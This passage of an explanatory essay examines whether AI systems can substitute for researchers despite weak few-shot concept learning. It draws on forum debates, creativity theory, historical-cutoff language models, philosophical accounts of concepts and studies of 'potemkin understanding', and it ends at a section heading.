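# Can AI systems substitute for researchers without grasping novel concepts?

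## The dispute and its background

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict text. Developers now use these models to build systems that write code, analyse data and prove theorems. People disagree about whether such systems can substitute for researchers, meaning do work that a researcher would otherwise have done. They often have different kinds of substitution in mind, which could cover a single task, a whole job or most of what a field produces. One reason for doubt is that language models learn differently from researchers. Researchers often encounter ideas that are new to them, or new to everybody, and usually learn them from a definition and a handful of examples, while language models get their skills from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. If that difference is fundamental, and if research depends on it, AI might remain a very good assistant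 but never replace researchers.

### The exchange of October 2025

In October 2025 the two sides debated in the comments under a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post, Yarrow Bouchard's *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025), put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within seven years at well below 0.1%. Bouchard defined AGI as a system at least equal to people in data efficiency, in reliability, in adapting to unfamiliar problems and in producing new ideas. Data efficiency means how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, so if a person can learn something from one example, the system must be able to as well. Bouchard argued that only such a system could plausibly automate all human labour.

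A commenter, NunoSempere, objected to the demand for data efficiency, writing "Your bar is too high" and arguing that AI could automate all human labour with less data efficiency. Bouchard replied that this was apparently untrue even of driving, and asked how AI could automate the work of scientists, philosophers and journalists "if it can't understand novel ideas".

The argument relies a good deal on the example of driving. Driving is routine, so if systems that learn slowly and cope badly with surprises cannot take it over, they should be even less able to take over science. A reply cited published crash data from the robotaxi company Waymo as evidence that such systems already drive more safely than people, and so replace a good deal of human labour without general intelligence. Bouchard answered that safety is only one part of competence, since a parked car is perfectly safe, that the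 company keeps its cars inside chosen areas, and that remote staff and engineers still do much of the work. The two sides disagreed about how to interpret the boundaries and the remote staff, either as a fair way to make up for weak learning or as a sign that people are still doing the job.

The inference from driving to science is weak in any case. How easy people find a task is a poor guide to how well machines do it. A driver also has to get every junction right the first time, while a mathematician can discard many failed attempts and keep the one that works.

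A second commenter took up the question about scientists directly. The bar for those jobs is lower, this person wrote, because AI is 100 times faster and 1,000 times cheaper than a human. The figures came with no measurement behind them and were probably only meant as orders of magnitude. What they were supposed to buy was brute force. The commenter's comparison was Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles, where someone with little mathematics and some basic programming can recover results that once took a great mathematician. Three recipes followed:

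- In mathematics, reread every paper, translate them all into Lean (a language in which a computer can check proofs), collect every well-specified open problem, and look for chains of earlier results that solve them.
- In clinical medicine, reread every randomised trial, rank the treatments for each disease by how well they work, and add cost data where there is any.
- In econometrics, gather every natural experiment that economists have used, think of other questions the same trick could answer, and rerun the analysis wherever the data exist.

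None of the recipes requires the system to come up with a concept that its field lacks, but they all require some judgement about what resembles what, and the econometric one requires the most.

Bouchard objected that even if models could do all of this, they would be doing some useful things, far from everything that human workers do. Bouchard also argued that models had not yet come up with a single interesting new idea in any field, a claim that predates the AI proofs of 2026. The commenter answered that the phrase "novel idea" meant almost nothing. A proof "is simply a->b", the commenter argued, and how anyone gets from a to b is irrelevant, so it still counts if a machine gets there by reading 16 million papers and combining them.

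### The argument in three premises

Nobody in the thread wrote the sceptical argument out in full. Applied to research, it goes roughly like this:

1. Research requires learning novel concepts from few examples.
2. AI systems do this poorly.
3. Nothing else about them can make up for it.

So AI systems cannot substitute for researchers.

The wording is somewhat ambiguous. If "requires" means that no research can happen without such learning, then premise 3 is redundant. The argument is easier to test if premise 1 describes how people currently do research and premise 3 adds that no other method can produce the same results.

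On this reading, the replies dispute different premises. NunoSempere disputes premise 3, granting that AI may be less data-efficient than people but denying that this settles anything. He doesn't explain how AI could make up for the inefficiency, but its speed and low cost provide an explanation. The second commenter compared this to an aeroplane, which doesn't need to flap its wings. The remark about a->b is an objection to premise 1 instead. If a proof is only a route from assumptions to conclusion, then at least in mathematics the result can be separated from whatever its discoverer had to learn on the way.

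The commenter challenged Premise 2 only briefly. Bouchard had asked whether a system that cannot learn new ideas from one or a few examples would count as AGI. The commenter replied with a link to Anthropic's announcement of "skills", packages of instructions that a model reads when a task calls for them, and asked for more precise definitions. The commenter presumably meant that a model that can follow new instructions is already learning from very little. Bouchard answered that a video embedded in the post had already dealt with this kind of learning.

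About three weeks later, Bouchard (2025) made the second premise central to the case in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*. Bouchard defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, and argues that a large stock of skills acquired inefficiently does not amount to it and that making the system bigger will not help.

The October post offers some evidence for premise 2. It cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who describes companies paying large workforces to write new training examples wherever a model's reasoning fails. Bouchard infers that some apparent gains in intelligence are really a long series of patches. The post also cites a study by Apple researchers using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Telling the model the algorithm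 for solving the puzzle did not improve its performance. This result shows unreliable execution, but it is weaker evidence that the model failed to grasp the idea. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks, and a solver who understands the method can still make a mistake in that many steps. The study also concerns models from 2025 or earlier.

Bouchard also considered the reply that perhaps nothing is so novel that a language model could not understand it from what it already knows. Bouchard argued that this just means models have very high data efficiency. That seems too quick. Someone who knows what a group is, in the algebraic sense, can understand the definition of a new type of group without examples, because the definition uses only familiar concepts. Even a slow learner can do this after acquiring those concepts. How many of the concepts that matter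 in research can be understood this way is a separate question, and the argument depends heavily on it.

### Two tests stated in advance

The thread is more useful than most such arguments because each side said what it would accept or expect. The commenter had cited a social media post about language models and mathematics. Bouchard read the post as describing search, with the models doing the job of Google Scholar and mathematicians putting the ideas together. In the same reply, which the commenter later called a fair point, Bouchard said that if a model were told to read the mathematical literature and come up with new proofs based on it, and did so, the result would be both a proof and a novel idea.

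This concedes a good deal, because the test depends only on the output. A proof assembled entirely from known results would pass, even if it contained no new concept. But the wording leaves the choice of theorem to the model, so a system that proves a conjecture that a person chose would meet the test only on a generous reading. The wording also doesn't require the theorem to be interesting, so it could admit a proof that 48,113 + 7,906 = 56,019, which may well be new to the literature. A sensible version has to require proofs that mathematicians would care about.

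The commenter's test was a forecast: they would "bet a lot of money" that the recipe for mathematics would become reality within two years, by about October 2027. Nobody set a stake or chose a judge. The forecast covers the method as well as the outcome. The method is to translate the literature into Lean, collect open problems, and chain together earlier results. If a model solved a famous problem some other way, that would support the general idea behind the bet but would not meet its terms.

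Neither test measures learning from few examples. A system could pass both and still learn very slowly, which is roughly what the commenter predicted. A pass would therefore count against premise 1 or premise 3, at least for mathematics, but not against premise 2.

### How the systems learn and work

Whether a language model "learns poorly" depends a good deal on where the learning happens.

The model itself is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position the network computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers train it on real text by lowering the average of

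−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually came next and p is the probability the network gave it. With natural logarithms the penalty is about 0.7 for a token that got a probability of one half, and about 4.6 for one that got 1%. After each batch of text the training program works out which way to nudge every weight so that the penalty would have been smaller, and nudges it slightly. The steps have to be small, since large ones tend to spoil what the network already does well. This is one reason why learning in the weights usually takes many examples.

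Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights after training, but the model can still learn from the text it is given, which is called in-context learning. For example, a capable model shown that 1 ⊕ 2 = 4 and 5 ⊕ 1 = 11 will work out that the made-up symbol means "double the left number and add the right one", and will answer 10 when asked for 3 ⊕ 4. It loses the rule when the text is gone, unless something outside the model has saved it.

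Bouchard originally titled the November post "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence". "Frozen" describes fixed weights well, but the link to Anthropic's skills was about context. So when the two sides discussed premise 2, they were partly talking about different kinds of learning.

After training a model on text, developers usually train it further with rewards. The model attempts a problem many times and a grader scores the attempts. Suppose 4 out of 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns 1 point, so the average score is 0.25. In one common scheme, each correct attempt counts as 0.75 better than average and each wrong one as 0.25 worse, and the training program shifts the weights to make the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely. No person has to write an example solution, but the attempts must still be graded, either by a second model that imitates human ratings or by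 a program that checks answers.

Mathematics has an unusually strict test of correctness. A program called a proof checker reads a proof written in a formal language and confirms that every step follows by an allowed rule. Lean is one such language with its own checker. Most research has nothing comparable. Bouchard similarly complains that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, have to be gradable by software, while few of the intellectual tasks that people do are.

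A model on its own only produces text. To have it carry out tasks, developers put it inside a harness, software that runs the model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a search or code to run. The harness executes the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A model working this way is called an agent. The harness may also keep notes between sessions, start many attempts in parallel and discard those that fail a check. Notes saved to a file can make a concept the model picked up in context available in a later session, without any change to the model's weights.

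All this makes tests of premise 2 harder to interpret. Charlie Guthmann, commenting on a proposal to test medical chatbots, divides an AI system into layers: the training on text, the later training, the amount of computation the model spends on thinking, the harness, the material in its context, and the surrounding tools and data that suit machines. As a heuristic, Guthmann suggests that someone who wants to show that AI can do a thing should try an old, weak model, because a success there very likely carries over to stronger ones, while someone who wants to show that AI cannot do it needs the newest model with the best equipment. If a bare model fails to learn a concept from three examples, that is evidence about that model, but premise 3 concerns everything else that someone might build around it.

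## What counts as a novel concept

The term "novel idea" is vague because people use "novel" in several ways. A concept can be new to a particular model or person. It can be new to a field, meaning that nobody working there has used it. Or it can be impossible to define using the concepts already available.

In 1925 Werner Heisenberg worked out an early form of quantum mechanics using tables of numbers with an odd rule for multiplying them. Max Born recognised the tables as matrices, which were new to Heisenberg and unfamiliar to most physicists, though mathematicians had studied them for decades. An AI system could do badly with concepts that are new to it but well at producing concepts that are new to a field, or the reverse. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that AI learns poorly from few examples, is mostly about the first ability, and Bouchard's complaint that models had come up with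 no interesting ideas is about the second.

In logic, a concept is definable from others exactly when some statement using only those others is true of all the things the concept covers and nothing else. To show that no such statement exists, it is enough to find a way of swapping objects that preserves every fact about the old concepts but not the new one. For example, replacing every integer n with −n preserves every fact about addition, since a + b = c exactly when (−a) + (−b) = −c, but it turns positive numbers into negative ones. So "positive" can't be defined from addition alone. It can be defined from addition and multiplication together, because the positive integers are exactly the nonzero integers that are sums of four squares. Whether a concept is definable therefore depends on which other concepts are available.

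Counting a concept as novel only if it can't be defined in existing terms is too strict for mathematics. Mathematicians can define nearly everything they use from the idea of a set, so by this standard they have hardly had a new concept in a century. In physics, the test excludes concepts that can be defined in old terms but still break with the old theory. One example is Max Planck's proposal that energy exchange happens in discrete amounts, E = hν, where ν is a frequency and h a constant. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) describes this as an assumption with no place in classical mechanics. Physicists already had energy, frequency and constants, and any of them could have written the formula down, but the old theory gave them no reason to allow it.

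New concepts also differ from new facts and new names. A new fact, such as that a particular large number is prime, uses concepts people already have, and a new name only relabels one of them. New combinations of concepts are harder to distinguish from new concepts. "Red and smaller than a microwave oven" is a new combination for most people, but few would call it a new concept, because it supports hardly any conclusions that its parts didn't already support. Many concepts that scientists value can also be defined as combinations of older ones, so the difference must be in what people can do with them. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) suggests a similar test, in which a new conceptual idea is one that makes people say "I get it now" and lets them build on it. This test is reasonable for ideas that people will use, but a concept that only machines found helpful would fail it.

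### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The standard classification comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody in history has had before. People can reach either sort in three ways:

- Combinational creativity links familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
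- Exploratory creativity works inside an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Rules generate the space, much as grammar generates sentences, and the explorer finds out what is in it.
- Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. If all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé allowed the string to close, and this opened up aromatic chemistry.

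Boden admits there is no clear line between exploring and transforming. Any rule change, however trivial, permits something the old rules excluded, so Boden suggests counting superficial tweaks as exploration and judging the rest case by case. Boden's earlier scheme, in *Precis of The creative mind* (1994), had only two classes and put exploration and transformation in the same one.

A related objection is that transformation is just exploration of a space of possible rules. Boden answers that exploration leaves all the initial rules unchanged. That answer works only if everyone agrees on what the initial rules were, and Boden also says that they are usually implicit. Kekulé's ring broke the rule if the rule was "carbon atoms form strings", but it was already allowed if the rule was "carbon atoms bond to one another". So whether an idea counts as transformational depends partly on how someone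 describes the earlier rules.

The classification is still useful for assessing premise 1, that research requires learning novel concepts. Boden thinks the vast majority of what historically creative scientists do is exploration, and that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring spaces that rarer moments of transformation had created. If so, most research requires concepts that were once new to the researcher, such as those of the field itself, but much less requires concepts new to everyone.

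### Cheap definitions

A definition that is new to a field is easy to produce. A topological space is a set of points with a choice of which subsets count as "open", and topologists have named dozens of properties that a subset can have. A short script could print every definition of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q". Forty properties would give 40 × 39 = 1,560 definitions. The idea comes from an online discussion about when AGI will arrive, where a participant guessed that some of the output would be new and useful and said that this would not be very impressive.

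The guess is believable. With "compact" for P and "closed" for Q, the script prints the definition of a KC space, which topologists have studied in its own right. With the two swapped, it only renames an old concept, because it prints a roundabout definition of a compact space, but the script has no way to distinguish the two cases.

The hard part is choosing among combinations, as Boden also argued in 2009. A computer can combine stored concepts endlessly, but it is hard to generate and prune the combinations so that many of them are interesting. Boden blamed computers' lack of rich world knowledge, a gap that language models have since gone a long way towards filling. RAND applies the point to results, which are easy to get by chaining known facts together. Interesting results are hard to get, and researchers judge what is interesting partly by taste and fashion. The participant who suggested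 the script would have been far more impressed if a language model had arrived at a standard definition of curvature before any person did.

### A model that has never met angular momentum

The same discussion produced a better test case. For a particle at position r with momentum p, the angular momentum is

L = r × p,

where the cross product × gives a vector at right angles to both, of length |r||p| sin θ, with θ the angle between them. Its rate of change is r × F, where F is the force on the particle. If the force points straight towards the origin, as the Sun's pull on a planet does when the Sun is at the origin, then r × F is zero and L never changes. It follows that the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. This is the kind of consequence that "red and smaller than a microwave oven" lacks.

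The proposal was to train a model on text with all mention of angular momentum removed, leaving in momentum and rotation. The model would then get some examples and time to think before answering questions about the missing concept. The proposer said success would be surprising. Another participant expected a good reasoning model to succeed because, given several problems that need the concept, it would notice that r × p keeps turning up and could then use it. The proposer agreed that this would not be so surprising and called the original example underspecified.

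It is hard to decide what to delete. Later ideas that rely on angular momentum presumably have to be deleted, but the cross product is a less clear case, because physicists had worked out angular momentum in great detail before anyone developed the cross product explicitly. Deleting it would make the model do something more like what the physicists did, since the cross product lets angular momentum be defined in one short formula. The choice of problems also matters, because whoever collects a set of problems that all need the same quantity has already done part of the work of discovering it.

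*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a general version that starts from a trained model. The experimenter picks a result and makes the model forget it, along with its paraphrases, the lemmas that lead to it and any longer chain of reasoning that would reconstruct it. The model then tries to derive the result again from permitted axioms, and a proof checker such as Lean checks the attempt. The paper reports no experiment. Current unlearning methods often suppress knowledge without removing it, and a little retraining can bring it back. The axioms also entail the theorem, so removing everything that entails it would leave the model nothing to start from, and the experimenter has to decide how much to remove.

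In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues take an easier approach, restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms. This makes it harder for a model to recall the solution, but the solution may still be stored in its weights.

### The 2025 debate over novel insights

These ambiguities affected a 2025 argument on the forum LessWrong. Cole Wyeth had written that language models "have never done anything important", and had neither proved a theorem that anyone cared about nor made a new connection in any science. Abram Demski asked readers for counterexamples and thought it "plausible (but not certain)" that some existed. Demski reasoned that a model trained to predict text builds a picture of the world from scattered information, and that this picture may contain things no document states. In one experiment Demski cited, researchers trained a model further on only the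 distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. The model made a new inference about a familiar concept, which falls short of forming a new concept.

Demski also passed on a rumour about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed it. The chemist assumed the idea was already on the internet but couldn't find it.

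Readers offered several better-documented cases, and other readers disputed each of them:

- Google's AI co-scientist suggested five hypotheses to a research team, one of which the team had already confirmed but not published. Sceptics pointed out that the team had published a related finding and given it to the system.
- DeepMind's FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, three points wide in each direction, with no three of them in a line. A language model wrote millions of programs and an evolutionary search kept the best. One critic saw the model as merely a part in a larger system.
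- Robert Ghrist and two co-authors credited language models with an interesting conjecture and with a more elegant proof of it than their own. But the authors had proved it first, and the result may not have been new.

One reader thought the objections held models to an odd standard, because mathematicians also think up five half-formed generalisations, reject four, find that the fifth fails too, and notice a useful object on the way. If a model supplies the candidates and a person filters them, the reader saw no reason to give the person all the credit. This seems right about credit, but the person still has to do the filtering, which is the laborious part in the topology example.

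Wyeth's standard was "conceptual knowledge production", but Wyeth also said that a proof of any open conjecture would count, unless someone had made up the conjecture for the purpose. The second standard is different because a proof establishes a new fact but may need no new concept. AI has now met the second standard, which leaves open whether its proofs contain new concepts. Humphries (2026) recounts in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved the VP versus VNP problem, a central question about the difficulty of algebraic computation.

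### Models with a historical cutoff

In most of these cases, nobody could be sure what the model had already read. Researchers can address this by training a model only on text from before some past date and testing whether it reaches a concept that people arrived at later. The concept would be new to both the model and the field at that date, and researchers would know from later work whether it was worth having. Asking a modern model to pretend it knows nothing after that date is no substitute, because this does not reliably remove later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

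The best-known version comes from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. With that cutoff, the model could read Einstein's published work on special relativity and his idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, but it would still have to get from there to curved spacetime.

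Tom Zahavy, also of Google DeepMind, thinks language models would fail. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that Einstein had too little data to generalise from, and that nobody can deduce axioms because deduction starts from them. Einstein therefore needed abduction, the invention of an explanatory hypothesis, and Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of the kind required. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* explains that Zahavy accepts that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does in making a diagnosis, and denies only that they can invent a cause for which language has no template. His argument shows that something beyond generalising and deducing is necessary, but whether training on text can produce it is still a question for experiment.

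The experiments so far have mostly failed. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article based on reporting in *Nature*, describes one by the independent researcher Michael Hla. Hla trained a model on text from before 1900, then described observations such as the photoelectric effect to it and gave it the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a light quantum, but it did not develop this further. Usually it imitated the physics prose of the period with little sign of understanding the physics.

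In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie, a language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It was the largest such model that they knew of in April 2026. They tested their historical models on writing Python programs, a kind of task no one in 1930 had seen, with a few example programs in context and 100 attempts per problem. The models solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Results were improving slowly with model size.

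These failures are weak evidence of what a stronger model could do. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens and compared it with other models on ARC. ARC is a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Weights (billions) | ARC, easy set | ARC, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
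| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the questions may be unfair to a model from 1913, but a system that does little better than guessing on school science was never likely to find general relativity. It does poorly partly because there is too little text to train on, and partly because scanning software garbles old books. In controlled tests by Levine and colleagues, models trained on raw scans achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would still be far weaker than current systems.

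A success would raise the opposite worry, that later text had leaked into the training data. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, list New Deal laws and give some details of the United Nations. Wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books can cause such leaks. According to Hla's model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of the base model includes some data from after 1900. Modern knowledge can also get in when developers teach the model to converse, because they often use a modern model as teacher or judge. Luo and colleagues avoided this by accepting only answers made up of words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words.

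Researchers check a cutoff by measuring a model's "surprise" at descriptions of events from different years. Surprise is the same penalty used in training, converted into bits per byte of text. It should rise for events after the cutoff, and it does for talkie and TypewriterLM. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, found that surprise rises for later years in models trained on older text, whether or not that text stops in 1840. One of those models had been trained on a collection that contained the test work. Rising surprise is therefore weak evidence of a clean cutoff. A few leaked pages about relativity would also hardly affect an average over thousands of events.

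*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a less informative result from another classical Chinese model. When asked about the internet, the model wrote about manufacturing quotas in the language of Qing dynasty officials, and it explained Bitcoin through ancient rituals involving jade. The answers were fluent and completely wrong. But the model was given only an unfamiliar word, with no definition or examples, so this shows that it makes up answers but is little evidence of whether it could learn the concept.

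More recent cutoffs avoid the shortage of text. *SciTBERT* (2026) is a family of models trained from scratch on scientific papers, patents and web pages, one for each year from 2013 to 2025. However, these models learn to fill in hidden words and are not built to work through a research problem. *InquiTree* (2026) instead tested capable modern agents on papers published after their training cutoffs, and the agents faltered. This comes closest to testing the systems people want to use for research, but a paper published after the cutoff may not contain any concept that the agents lack.

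## What it means to grasp a concept

The historical models did so badly that nobody needed an exact standard for having learned a concept. The standard matters for stronger models, because a model can define a concept perfectly and then misuse it. Grasping a concept, as opposed to reciting its definition, means being able to apply it to new cases, draw inferences with it and notice when it is misused.

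### A ladder of abilities

In game theory, a strategy is strictly dominant if it pays its player more than any alternative, whatever the other players do. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting pays 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is strictly dominant. Someone can know this concept to very different degrees:

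| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| State the definition | Say that a strictly dominant strategy beats every alternative, whatever the others do |
| Sort cases | Pick out the games that have such a strategy from a pile of payoff tables |
| Draw inferences | See that a player can't have two of them, since each would have to beat the other |
| Solve a problem with it | Work out that two self-interested players of the prisoner's dilemma will both defect |
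| See when it does not apply | Notice that always defecting is no longer dominant when the players meet repeatedly |
| Explain it | Show a beginner why a player with such a strategy needn't guess what the others will do |

The repeated game is a good test of understanding. Suppose the players meet ten times, and one of them cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Always defecting against this player earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, and always cooperating earns 10 × 3 = 30. Someone who had only memorised "defecting is dominant" would miss that cooperating scores higher here.

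People don't always acquire these abilities in order. Children can pick out dogs years before they can define one, and some good mathematicians are terrible at explaining things. But a person who has some of these abilities usually has the others, so a teacher can test two or three and assume the rest.

### Accounts of having a concept

Philosophers disagree about what it means to have a concept, so they also disagree about whether a system with only some of these abilities has one.

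On one view, a concept is a set of abilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the concept CAT might be the ability to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett defended this view by arguing that an image or symbol in the mind would itself need interpreting, so positing one adds nothing to the explanation. On this view, a system with half the abilities has half the concept, and there is no further fact about whether it "really" has it. Critics object that the view explains little about the mental processes behind the abilities, or about how people can think an unlimited number of new thoughts.

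Inferential theories identify a concept by its relations to other concepts. PLUS, for example, is the concept that plays the right role in inferences about addition. PhilPapers' *Inferential theories of concepts* distinguishes local versions, on which a few inferences fix the concept, from holistic ones, on which many or all of them do. If a few inferences are enough, a model that draws them has the concept of strict dominance even if it makes other errors about it. If all of them count, those errors mean the model has a slightly different concept from an economist's. But two economists who disagree about some consequence would also have different concepts, so the holistic version is a poor way to distinguish machines from people.

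Cognitive scientists now usually treat concepts as mental representations, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. On this view, a concept carries meaning and combines with other representations to form thoughts. McGinn infers in *Fodor on Concept Possession* that having a concept typically enables someone to think about something, but that having the concept doesn't consist in that ability. A person who can't speak may still know what a word means. So a model that sorts cases badly might have the concept but fail to use it. Conversely, Daniel Dennett pointed out that it may make sense to say a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early, even though nothing in the program represents that thought.

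The views can be combined, and the choice between them matters less for substitution than for philosophy, because a laboratory that uses an AI system benefits only from what the system does. The system's representations would still be worth knowing about if they helped predict what it will do in untried cases.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle published the best-known argument that performance is not enough for understanding in 1980. He imagines sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back correct answers without understanding a word of Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program does nothing that he doesn't do, so Searle concludes that running the program can't be enough for understanding.

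The most common response, the systems reply, is that Searle doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, including the rules, stored symbols and notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the whole system, walk outside and hold conversations, and still not know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a rejoinder from David Cole and Ned Block, who argue that memorising the program wouldn't make Searle identical with the system. The result would be more like two people in one head. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?", the answer doesn't describe Searle or draw on his memories, so his failure to understand it proves little about whether anything else does.

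The rejoinder seems right to block Searle's inference, but it doesn't show that the system understands. The hamburger example is more persuasive than a mathematical one would be, because most people know hamburgers by sight and taste. If someone drew every correct inference about strict dominance, it is much less clear what they would still be missing.

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) makes an argument related to Searle's, that the standard definitions of reasoning do not fit the computations language models perform. But neither argument helps predict where a model will fail. Searle stipulates that his room answers every question correctly, so it has every ability on the ladder that could show up in writing.

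### Potemkin understanding

Actual models fail in unexpected places. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts by explaining why exams work for people. An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two exposes the mistake.

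They make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let f* be the correct interpretation. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions such that any interpretation a human might hold that agrees with f* on all of S also agrees with f* everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding when it agrees with f* on S but not everywhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. If models can misunderstand in ways that people never do, then passing a human exam doesn't show that a model understands the material.

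In the main test, a correct definition counted as the sign of understanding a concept. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, then had to use them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to generate an example, and 40% when asked to edit something so that it did or didn't fit the concept. For sorting examples, the paper reports a rate of 0.55, which is double the actual error rate of about 28% because the paper scales it so that guessing scores 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on LessWrong, halves all three figures, but only the sorting figure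 needs halving.

A better objection in the post is that the study has no human baseline. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply. Some tasks were hard, too. One asked for a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. A model could fail that through an arithmetic error. Success on other tasks depended on whether three psychologists thought a Reddit post showed, say, "naive cynicism". Each model generated only one example per concept, and results varied widely between domains. Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 failed none in psychology.

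Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether the models had a consistent but wrong idea of each concept or no consistent idea. Each model produced examples and non-examples, and later had to classify them without being told which was which. In a separate test, models wrote new questions related to an exam question they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded both their answers and deliberately spoiled versions. With the doubling removed, two pairs of models compare as follows:

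| Model | Trained to reason at length? | Contradicts its own examples | Grades its own answers inconsistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 32% | 23% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 1.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 2% | 25% |

So the reasoning models were far more consistent about their own examples but no better at the grading test, possibly because they wrote themselves harder questions. The grading test also counts some mistakes that have little to do with concepts. For example, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, and then marked this answer wrong. That looks more like a mistake in counting generations than a strange idea of what a cousin is.

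### Whether later models narrow the gap

These models date from early 2025 or before. Later studies find similar gaps, but they use different tests, so their results don't show how far the original rates have fallen.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 with their reasoning switched off. On one kind of task, they judged 93% to 96% of proposed answers correctly. When they had to list all the acceptable answers, GPT-5.1 did 26 points worse and Opus 8 points worse. Both also had a large gap between judging and listing on code. In another condition, GPT-5.1's 26-point gap shrank to less than one point, so it had at least some of the ability it had failed to show.

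*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found something similar in models with downloadable weights. On one benchmark, the models scored 21 to 72 points lower at applying facts about what a character knows than at stating them. On another, the gap was at most 8.5 points, and changes to the procedure closed part of it. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) reports that newer reasoning models that have inferred a rule also often fail to apply it to every test case.

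Noticing misuse is harder to test, because a charitable reader also overlooks small errors. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions with planted errors, and every model missed the same 69. The study's two reasoning models both accepted another 78 faulty definitions that at least one of the other models rejected. One of these described a standby component, which takes over when a primary component fails. The altered version said only that it takes over when a failure occurs. Many engineers would probably let that pass. It is more worrying that some models noted a problem with a definition in their written reasoning and then accepted it anyway.

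The same thing happens with flawed problems. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that one older model noted the flaw in eight replies but still gave numbers for an impossible state in five of them. For example, it gave the forces left in a structure under a load that would already have made it collapse. Newer models are clearly better at handling flawed problems. Of 24 that both models answered, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on 19 and worse on none.

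### Looking inside the model

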